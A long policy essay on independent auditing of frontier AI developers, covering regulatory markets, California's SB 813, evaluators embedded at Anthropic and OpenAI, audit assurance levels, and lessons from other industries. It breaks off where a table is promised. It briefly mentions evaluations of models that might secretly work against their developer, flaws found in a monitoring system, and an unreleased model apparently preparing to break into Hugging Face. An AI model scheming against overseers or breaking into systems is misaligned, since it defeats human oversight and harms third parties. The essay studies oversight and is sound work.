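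A private regulator could also hold licences from several countries, each with its own required outcomes. A developer could then enter all of those countries' markets by hiring that one regulator, and the countries would not have to agree on a common standard first.

### The most lenient regulator

A developer that can choose its regulator might choose the least strict one. Hadfield and Clark reply that regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on results, because a regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes the government requires would lose its licence.

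The strength of this reply depends on how likely a lenient regulator is to lose its licence. Suppose a regulator could earn an extra $3 million a year by being lenient, and its licence is worth $20 million in future profits. Leniency is profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is above 15% a year. If the government never revokes licences, leniency is profitable however good the written rules are.

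Outcomes are also hard to measure when the harm is rare. Cars crash often enough for a government to see within a year that one regulator's clients are doing badly. But suppose a careful regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless regulator's clients have a 2% chance. The chance of a clean record after five years would be 95% for the careful regulator and 90% for the careless one. The government could not tell them apart by waiting, and waiting would risk the catastrophe it wants to prevent.

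The government could instead attack some of the models that each regulator had passed and see what the regulator had missed. Hadfield and Clark suggest a similar check for regulators of drones. But the government would then need some of the technical skill that the market was supposed to supply. Hadfield and Clark argue that overseeing five or ten regulators is easier than overseeing 1,000 companies. This is true for AI in hiring or banking, but there are only about a dozen frontier developers.

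Such a small market causes other problems. If five regulators shared 12 clients, losing one client would cost a regulator about 40% of its income, and revoking one regulator's licence would leave two or three developers looking for a new regulator at once. Hadfield and Clark concede that a competitive market would be difficult to sustain with only two or three developers. They suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching easier. Easier switching would help good regulators win clients, but it would also make a developer's threat to leave more convincing.

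Private regulators could fail without adequate government oversight, as private checks did in two other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were largely safe from lawsuits over bad ratings. The FAA's oversight of Boeing was badly underfunded before the two 737 MAX crashes.

The way a government pays regulators could also backfire. *Both eyes open* (2023), a game-theory study of regulatory markets, warns against rewarding regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies would learn to behave safely when regulators were making an effort, so regulators would stop earning rewards and stop improving their tests. The study recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. Its model assumes a government strong enough to make every AI company hire a regulator,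 which no government has yet done for frontier models.

### California's SB 813

SB 813, a California bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, started out close to this idea but became much milder. Many descriptions of it are out of date. For example, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) prints the enacted text under a summary of an earlier draft, and that summary includes a state commission that the law does not create.

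CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the official digests of the successive versions, which differ mainly as follows.

| | Early version | Commission version | Law signed September 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the private bodies | The attorney general, for three years at a time | A new AI standards and safety commission | The Government Operations Agency |
| What the private bodies do | Certify models and withdraw certificates | At first, carry out a plan for reducing AI risks and report each year | Assess risks and report each year on their methods |
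| Effect in court | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care | No such presumption | An audit counts as evidence but does not settle the case |

The presumption in the early version was a liability shield. Someone injured by an AI product often has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. If the model had a certificate at the time of the injury, the court would have assumed the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits if they submit to private governance bodies.

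A liability shield gives developers a reason to join a voluntary scheme. If a developer expects to pay $50 million in damages over a model's life, and a certificate would cut that to $20 million, the developer would pay up to $30 million for the certificate. But a lenient certifier would provide the same protection as a strict one, and the people the developer injured would lose most of the $30 million. A shield therefore makes sense only if the state removes bad certifiers quickly.

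The law has no shield. It creates a category of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are AI auditors that the Government Operations Agency has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. By January 1, 2028, the agency must decide how auditors apply, what criteria they must meet, and when it will suspend or remove them. Grounds for removal include misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

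The independence rules let an IVO charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency also has to consider whether the company controls the IVO and whether the IVO's financial relationships affect its judgement.

An IVO's own duties are light. It must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methods, along with any changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence. The first summary is due no sooner than 12 months after its designation. It can redact trade secrets and security information, but it must describe and justify any redactions and keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't require an IVO to tell the state when it finds a dangerous model.

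The law does not require any developer to hire an IVO. In the announcement *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney's office calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". It is flexible because the agency must review its criteria regularly and can revise them without a new statute.

The timetable is slow for a voluntary scheme. The agency's deadline falls almost 16 months after the governor signed the law. If task length doubles every four months, as estimated, it would grow about 15-fold in that time. If the agency designated its first IVO on the deadline, the first annual report would not arrive before January 2029.

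Developers may still want an IVO's audit as evidence in court or because another law requires one, as Illinois' SB 315 will from 2028. The IVO law could also help California prepare for its November plan, which relies on licensed verifiers, because the state should at least have a way to choose them by 2028.

A companion bill, AB 1405, addressed a simpler problem: anyone can claim to be an AI auditor. As drafted in 2025, it would have created a public state registry where auditors enrol and people can report their misconduct. Unlike designation as an IVO, registration would not mean that the state had looked at an auditor's expertise. According to CalMatters, earlier versions of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 passed, but the final law dropped that condition.

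### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's June 2026 framework, which accompanied Amodei's essay, would require outside review and give the government the power to act on the results. It would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

Each of these developers would test its own models and publish regular reports on their risks. It would also have to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the tests and the reports. Government and industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they had enough money and access.

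The government, rather than the evaluator, could "block or deter" the deployment of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would rise with the developer's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. In its summary, Anthropic sets no deadline for deciding whether to block a model and says policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. Like other powers over deployment, the power to block a model might not cover one that is still in training or testing.

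### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could follow a model through training and talk to the people who build it, instead of testing a nearly finished product from outside.

Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. The choice was awkward because Anthropic pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

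In October, Anthropic added METR as an outside evaluator on much better terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access the company is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact some information. METR is at the top level, with access like an employee's and publication rights similar to those at the middle level.

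OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. The table shows what both companies have arranged.

| Company | Evaluator | Work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
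| Anthropic | Faculty | Tests models and checks whether they behave as intended | Early stage, with more limited access than METR |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developer | Cannot freely publish what staff tell it |
| OpenAI | METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a second study not yet settled |
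| OpenAI | Transluce | Spends six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman had promised to match Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not kept that promise. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, can talk only to certain people and work there only on short projects. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the agreements a retreat. They are hardly neutral, but they were closely involved in the outside review of the Hugging Face breach. The listed terms support the criticism,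 at least for this first phase.

### Who decides what the public reads

When he made his pledge, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

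The companies have reason to worry. An evaluator who works at one developer and then another could carry valuable secrets between them, even by accident, and a detailed account of how to fool a monitoring system would help an attacker. Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks, as METR (2026) does by sorting what it learns into six levels of confidentiality and limiting who can see the most sensitive material. But the information a company most wants to keep secret may be what readers need to judge a risk.

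Anthropic's agreement with METR partly solves this. Anthropic can't veto findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what was removed. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a similar safeguard. If Apollo learns something important from an employee and can't confirm it independently, it needs a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing it. OpenAI can refuse, but Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

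Some earlier terms were more restrictive. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring system after their summer trial, but agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not say what OpenAI had removed, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR (2026) also disclosed that its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff.

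Evaluators may hold back even when developers have no veto. After the Hugging Face review, METR and Redwood said OpenAI's feedback had led to no important cuts beyond the redactions. But they said some of their writing and editing decisions reflected a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

### What an audit can establish

"Audit" can mean anything from a few weeks spent questioning a model to years spent inside a company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates are what they thought feasible in January 2026.

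| Level | Length and cost | What it can find | What it can miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Other systems, or anything the company hides | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Careless safety work and selective use of test results | Secret training runs and skilled fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
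| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new ways to cheat | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system and mostly believes what the company says about it. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, interviews staff and checks that the model it is examining is the one customers use. At AAL-3, the auditor can look at anything in the company. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor assumes the company might cheat, such as under an agreement between the United States and China.

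Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and so have an interest in more auditing, but the group is frank about how little the lower-level audits can show. An AAL-1 audit would typically conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a certain ability, which doesn't establish that the model lacks it.

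An accurate audit of one system can also mislead people about the company as a whole. An AAL-1 audit of GPT-5.6 Sol in early July could have been favourable while an unreleased OpenAI model was preparing to break into Hugging Face. An audit may also be out of date within days if the developer gives the model a new tool or relaxes a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

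METR's role at Anthropic appears to go beyond AAL-1 and has some features of AAL-2, such as broad access to internal systems. It does not meet AAL-3, which requires full access to every model.

### Can auditors keep up?

A shortage of qualified people is probably a bigger obstacle than money. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at Anthropic's proposed $500 million threshold. But assigning six evaluators to each of a dozen frontier developers would require 72 people who understand frontier models well and don't work for a company that builds them.

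Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and thought METR's staff would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. But the two outside researchers in OpenAI's summer trial found serious weaknesses in three weeks. A small team can therefore find problems, though it can't say much about the areas it had no time to examine.

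Getting access can take up much of that time. METR and Redwood planned two days for the Hugging Face investigation but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. Other reviews rely largely on documents the company chooses to share. For one review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Evaluators could waste less time if the law listed what a developer must hand over on the first day.

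Testing methods have to change as well. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier tests treated models like chatbots, with prompts that imitated a user's question. Such tests provide little evidence about how an agent performs when it works for hours with software tools. Even with METR's newer methods, its June estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on judgement calls in the scoring.

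Reviews also take time to complete and publish. METR published reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report on October 20 and November 5, at least seven and nine weeks after the report. The summary of the summer trial at OpenAI appeared 72 days after the work ended. Apollo's project will last four months, about the time it takes for the length of tasks AI models can complete to double, so OpenAI may well have a newer model by the time the public reads about the ones Apollo studied.

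Publication speed is a poor measure of how quickly an evaluator can help, though. OpenAI had the full report on its monitoring system before the public saw the summary, so it could start repairs early. An embedded evaluator can warn staff the same day it finds a problem. Slow publication does more to delay rule changes, because legislators and other developers can't learn from a problem until they hear about it.

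Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check different parts of an AI company at different intervals. Auditors would examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and use software to watch for daily changes. Private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's proposed market would also use AI to do much of the monitoring. This could save a lot of labour, but if the auditor's tools ran on a model from the company under audit, a flaw in that model could affect both the company's work and the audit of it.

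### Who can order a halt

Finding a dangerous model doesn't give an evaluator any power to stop it. The schemes differ a good deal on this point.

| Scheme | Who could order a halt | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Probably the private regulator, if the government has authorised it | Hours, if the contract allows |
| SB 813, early version | Nobody, since a certifier could only withdraw its certificate | – |
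| SB 813 as enacted, and AB 1405 | Nobody | – |
| Anthropic's proposal | The government, for deployment | No stated deadline |
| Embedded evaluators | Only the developer | Hours, if it accepts the warning |

Revoking a private regulator's licence would not stop a model either. The developer would have to find another regulator, and someone would have to decide whether the model could keep running in the meantime.

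OpenAI staff, for example, did not stop the tests after the company's June 27 security alert. An embedded evaluator with no deadline to meet might have recognised the danger and persuaded them to stop. But if OpenAI had still disagreed, the evaluator could only have kept arguing or, if the contract allowed it, gone public.

California's November plan would let state officials order a halt. Alternatively, a licensed evaluator could be allowed to pause one activity for, say, 72 hours, and the pause would then lapse unless an official extended it. A false alarm would delay the activity by three days. The official would have time to understand the evidence, and no private firm could shut down a company indefinitely.

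### Auditors who please their clients

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. SB 813 prevents the most blatant deals by banning payment that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor with a $1 million annual contract could still lose the next year's contract if it writes a harsh report.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a favourable report, and wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. An outside body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for firms that audit American listed companies. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

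The most direct remedy is for a public body to collect the fee from the developer and choose the auditor, as researchers tried with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. This conflicts with the regulatory market, where regulators compete because developers can choose between them. A government could combine the two by letting developers choose their regulator and randomly selecting a second one to repeat some of the tests. If the second regulator found a serious problem that the first had missed, the government would have grounds to withhold payment or revoke a licence.

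Refusing payment also helps, but it doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR's *Featured Research* says the organisation takes no money for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. METR can't do much of this work without that access, and under a voluntary scheme a company can decline to renew it after a critical report. A law could give accredited evaluators a right of access for a fixed term, whatever they find, but SB 813 doesn't give IVOs this right.

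## Has fast, delegated rule-making worked in other industries?

Other industries have used most of the arrangements proposed for AI, some of them for decades. These arrangements can be compared by how long a rule change took, who could overrule the rule-maker, what happened to safety, and how closely the industry resembles frontier AI. Only one of the cases below, on pollution audits in India, includes a randomised experiment. In the others, several things changed at once, so it is harder to tell what effect any one rule had.

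### Trading halts after the flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and then mostly recovered within minutes. The Dow Jones index fell more than 600 points in about five minutes, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012). InvestmentNews' *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings* (2010) puts the loss at $862 billion in 20 minutes. Exchanges could already halt the whole market after a large fall, but the crash didn't trigger a halt.

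At the SEC's request, the exchanges and FINRA filed a rule for individual stocks (White & Case, *SEC Approves Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers*). The SEC (2010) took public comments, then approved the rule on June 10, 35 days after the crash. If the price of an S&P 500 stock moved 10% within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading that stock for five minutes. The exchanges could start applying the rule the next day, and it would expire on December 10 unless the SEC extended it.

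The SEC could move this fast because it already had the power to approve exchange rules and only a few exchanges had to act. A five-minute halt also does investors little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. The SEC acted without waiting for a full explanation of the crash, which its staff and another agency's staff published only on September 30.

The first version was crude, and the SEC improved it in stages. On June 30, the SEC asked for comments on extending the halts to the larger Russell 1000 index and some funds, and it approved the extension on September 10. It didn't approve a better design, which prevents trades outside a price band, until May 31, 2012, almost 25 months after the crash.

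The halts have a mixed record. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and funds under the newer rule on August 24, 2015. Some funds stopped trading while the shares they held kept trading, which made the funds harder to price. The exchanges later adjusted the rule, and could see what to change because they had a record of every trade.

A similar rule for AI would need something as easy to measure as a share price. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspicious agents is probably the closest equivalent, but staff still have to judge whether an alert is real, and the rule binds only one company. Exchanges can cancel a clearly mistaken trade, but nobody can recall a model's weights after someone has copied them.

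### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Treaties normally change slowly because an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. The Protocol has a faster procedure, called an adjustment, for tightening the limits on chemicals it already lists.

Under the *Montreal Protocol*, countries base adjustments on scientific assessments, and the treaty's secretariat circulates each proposal at least six months before the meeting where countries decide on it. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The decision then binds every member, including those that voted against it. Under a clause in University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*,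 it normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

In one case, countries adopted adjustments on December 7, 1995, and most of them took effect 242 days later, on August 5, 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The process took about 14 months, counting the notice period before the vote.

The United Nations records that countries adopted both adjustments and an amendment at the 1997 meeting, so the two procedures can be compared directly. The adjustments took effect in mid-1998, while the amendment took effect in November 1999, and only for countries that had ratified it. The Kigali Amendment, which added a new group of chemicals, took even longer in some countries. Canada Treaty Series' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer* (2019) dates its adoption to October 15, 2016, and its start in Canada to January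 1, 2019. The United States ratified it only in 2022.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. By November 1992, countries had agreed to end almost all use by 1996, through adjustments that the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* describes as binding on all members. The treaty's scientific panel reported in 2022 that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the listed chemicals, and it expected the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040. Its assessments show that under the 1987 limits alone, ozone-destroying chlorine would have kept building up. The faster adjustment procedure deserves some of the credit, along with the treaty's amendments and a fund that helped poorer countries pay for the change.

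The procedure is fast only for dangers the treaty already covers. For AI, the urgent danger may well be a capability nobody has listed, which would need the slow route. A law could reduce this problem by defining the duty broadly, as the EU's code of practice does in calling for developers to look for new systemic risks.

Two other features of the ozone case are hard to copy. Companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, so they didn't have to give up the business. Scientists could also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018, they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and the next year another team traced much of it to eastern China. There is no comparable way to detect a secret training run from outside.

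### The electricity grid's standards

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve each standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), Covino's model for an AI rule-maker. FERC can also enforce the standards itself (Federal Register, 2026).

NERC has strong powers but isn't quick. In August 2016, a wildfire in California briefly disturbed the grid, and equipment at solar plants reacted badly, disconnecting about 1,200 megawatts of solar power. One of the standards meant to address such failures, PRC-030-1, requires owners of solar, wind and battery plants to investigate unexpected changes in output. The dates below come from NERC (2026).

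| Date | Step | Days since first draft |
|---|---|---|
| April 9, 2024 | NERC posts the first draft, which gets 21% support | 0 |
| July 2024 | The second draft gets 31% | about 90 |
| September 2024 | The final draft passes with 71% | about 170 |
| November 4, 2024 | NERC sends the standard to FERC | 209 |
| February 20, 2025 | FERC approves it | 317 |
| October 1, 2026 | The standard takes effect | 905 |

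The drafting and voting took less time than the preparation period after approval. Some of that period is reasonable, since owners may have to change how they monitor hundreds of plants. But work on the draft began more than seven years after the wildfire. Other standards have taken longer to draft. *March 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026) lists three projects that FERC approved in February 2026. They appear to have started in 2020, 2021 and 2022, based on their project numbers.

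Much of the delay comes from the way NERC makes decisions. Companies that must follow a standard vote on it, along with customers and public bodies. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025) reports that membership of the voting body fell by 15% between 2017 and 2024, and that the groups representing electricity users have long had too few members. In 2024, after the normal process failed to produce agreement, NERC's board twice used a special power to finish a standard itself. It had held that power for more than a decade without using it.

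Reform has also been slow. NERC told FERC that its 2023 changes had had "only a modest effect" on speed and flexibility. The board accepted a larger overhaul in February 2026, and a phased start was due in May (Mitchell, 2026, *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase*). The overhaul includes twice-yearly reviews of priorities, simpler voting and faster routes for some standards (Mitchell, *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*).

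The safety record is hard to judge. The 2003 blackout led Congress to give NERC's standards legal force, and no American blackout in the next 20 years matched it. But after a freeze shut down power plants in Texas in 2011, NERC relied on voluntary guidance about preparing for winter. A worse freeze in February 2021 left more than 4.5 million homes there without power, and more than 200 people died. FERC approved the first mandatory rules on winter preparation that August.

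An AI body that let developers vote on each standard could face similar or worse delays because frontier developers, unlike most grid operators, compete for the same customers. FINRA's board can propose a rule without a member vote, which seems a better model if speed matters. NERC's special power might also be worth copying, but an AI body would probably need to use it more often than twice in a decade.

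### Peer pressure among nuclear operators

The nuclear industry set up its own safety body faster than Congress could have. A reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down on March 28, 1979. By December, the companies that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Thomas points out that no agency supervises INPO, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closely monitors the plants.

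INPO sends teams, which include engineers from other companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams look at how people work as well as whether the plant meets the NRC's rules. Each plant gets a grade, and INPO's president presents the results to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, Joseph Rees argues that the pressure worked because another serious accident at any plant might have led the public to demand the closure of all of them.

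Peer pressure alone did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did little. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and the company's top two executives left the following year. INPO knew the plant's problems in detail and the NRC could close it, so each made the other more effective.

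Reactors became more reliable in those years. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and one or none a year by the late 1990s. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Both bodies missed serious problems. In 2002, after years of warning signs, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid.

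AI developers depend on each other's safety to some extent, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model would bring pressure on the others. But the commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill noted in 2011 that nuclear operators could share safety information easily because they weren't direct competitors. Sharing would be harder for AI developers, who compete directly and whose methods are valuable secrets. Competition doesn't always reduce safety, though. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman found that safety improved at reactors that moved from price-regulated utilities to companies selling power on the open market.

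The lack of a regulator is a bigger difference. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could copy INPO's inspections and its private meetings of chief executives, but no agency comparable to the NRC could shut down a developer that ignored the Authority. INPO's confidentiality would also be harder to accept without such an agency, because the public would have to trust the companies to correct one another in private.

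### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has long let aircraft makers do part of its certification work. Authorised Boeing employees act for the FAA in checking that a design meets the rules, while Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA delegates this work because the company has more engineers who understand the product, which is much the same reason for using private AI regulators.

Early in the 737 MAX programme, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91, according to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The plane had software that could automatically push its nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful in 2016, but key FAA staff didn't know about the change, including those who decided how much training pilots needed. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. Faulty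 sensor readings set off the software in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

A House committee's investigation, also published in 2020, found failures of several kinds.

- Access failed because Boeing did not clearly tell the FAA how powerful the software had become.
- Independence was weak. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied reported possible undue pressure.
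- Boeing's incentives pointed the wrong way. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training.
- The FAA lacked capacity, with an office of about 45 people overseeing some 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work.

The FAA's emergency powers didn't make up for these failures. The FAA issued instructions to pilots nine days after the first crash. In December 2018, it estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes fly while Boeing worked on one. It grounded them on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash and after China and the European Union had acted. An official who can order a halt within hours may still wait months if the company promises a fix.

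Congress changed the system in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. The FAA must now approve the individual engineers who do the delegated work, and companies face penalties for interfering with them.

Delegation alone probably didn't cause the crashes, because flying had become much safer over the decades in which the FAA used it. The more specific mistake was leaving work with Boeing after an important design change. AI models change even more often between testing and release, so Brundage and colleagues' suggestion that findings lapse when a model changes would address a similar problem. Such mistakes are easier to find in aviation, because investigators can examine the wreckage and the flight recorder and compare a crash with decades of earlier ones.

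### Credit ratings before 2008

Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely they are to be repaid. Before the financial crisis, the bank that put together a bond usually chose and paid the agency that rated it. Regulators also let banks and pension funds rely on the ratings, so whether an investment was allowed could depend on a private company's opinion. A liability shield for certified AI models, as in the early version of SB 813, would give private assessors similar influence.

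The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

The credit rating agencies didn't need anyone's permission to change their methods and could have revised a rating in a day. They waited until mid-2007 to begin mass downgrades, well after the housing market had begun to decline. Their ability to act quickly was of little use because a stricter agency risked losing business to its rivals.

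In a note on credit ratings, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that separate this incentive from a lack of skill. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than its business-oriented rating team, and that the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

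The SEC's oversight was also weak. Congress did not give it power to register and inspect rating agencies until 2006, and the rules took effect in mid-2007, after the agencies had issued most of the bad ratings. The law still barred the SEC from regulating how agencies reached their ratings. Access to information about the loans was a smaller problem, because the agencies could have asked for more and refused to rate a security without it.

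In May 2010, the Senate voted to have a public board assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind. The final law only required a study, and the SEC never adopted the idea. It is therefore unclear whether taking the choice of agency away from the issuer would have helped, but an experiment with pollution auditors in India tested a similar reform.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme in the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who sent the results to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. An audit cost an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). That was too little to pay for all the required measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

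Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They started with all 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to this type of audit, and randomly placed 233 of them in the new system. The other 240 stayed in the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, which could not choose another one.
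2. A central fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, and the rest earned 40,000 or 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

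The researchers also back-checked some plants in the old system near the end of the second year to compare the two systems. The table shows the results, including those for particulates (fine particles in the air).

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
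| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly for plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the new system. Duflo and colleagues cannot say which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since the auditors' readings rose sharply when it began.

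Plants also polluted less under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, reports a 28% fall. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

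The dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts in pollution, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern fairly well. Accurate audits changed the behaviour of companies that had reason to fear the regulator. It usually threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but rarely did so when a plant was only slightly over.

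Gujarat then slowly adopted the reform. The regulator approved changes in 2012, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, and software began assigning auditors at random across the state in March 2015, more than five years after the experiment started. 3ie attributes the reform partly to the regulator's involvement from the beginning and to wide agreement that the old audits didn't work. The experiment covered only two years, so it can't show whether auditors and back-checkers would start colluding later.

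### What carries over to AI

The table shows how long some of these rule changes took and how much AI task length would grow in the same time, using the four-month estimate. The intervals start at different points, so they are only roughly comparable.

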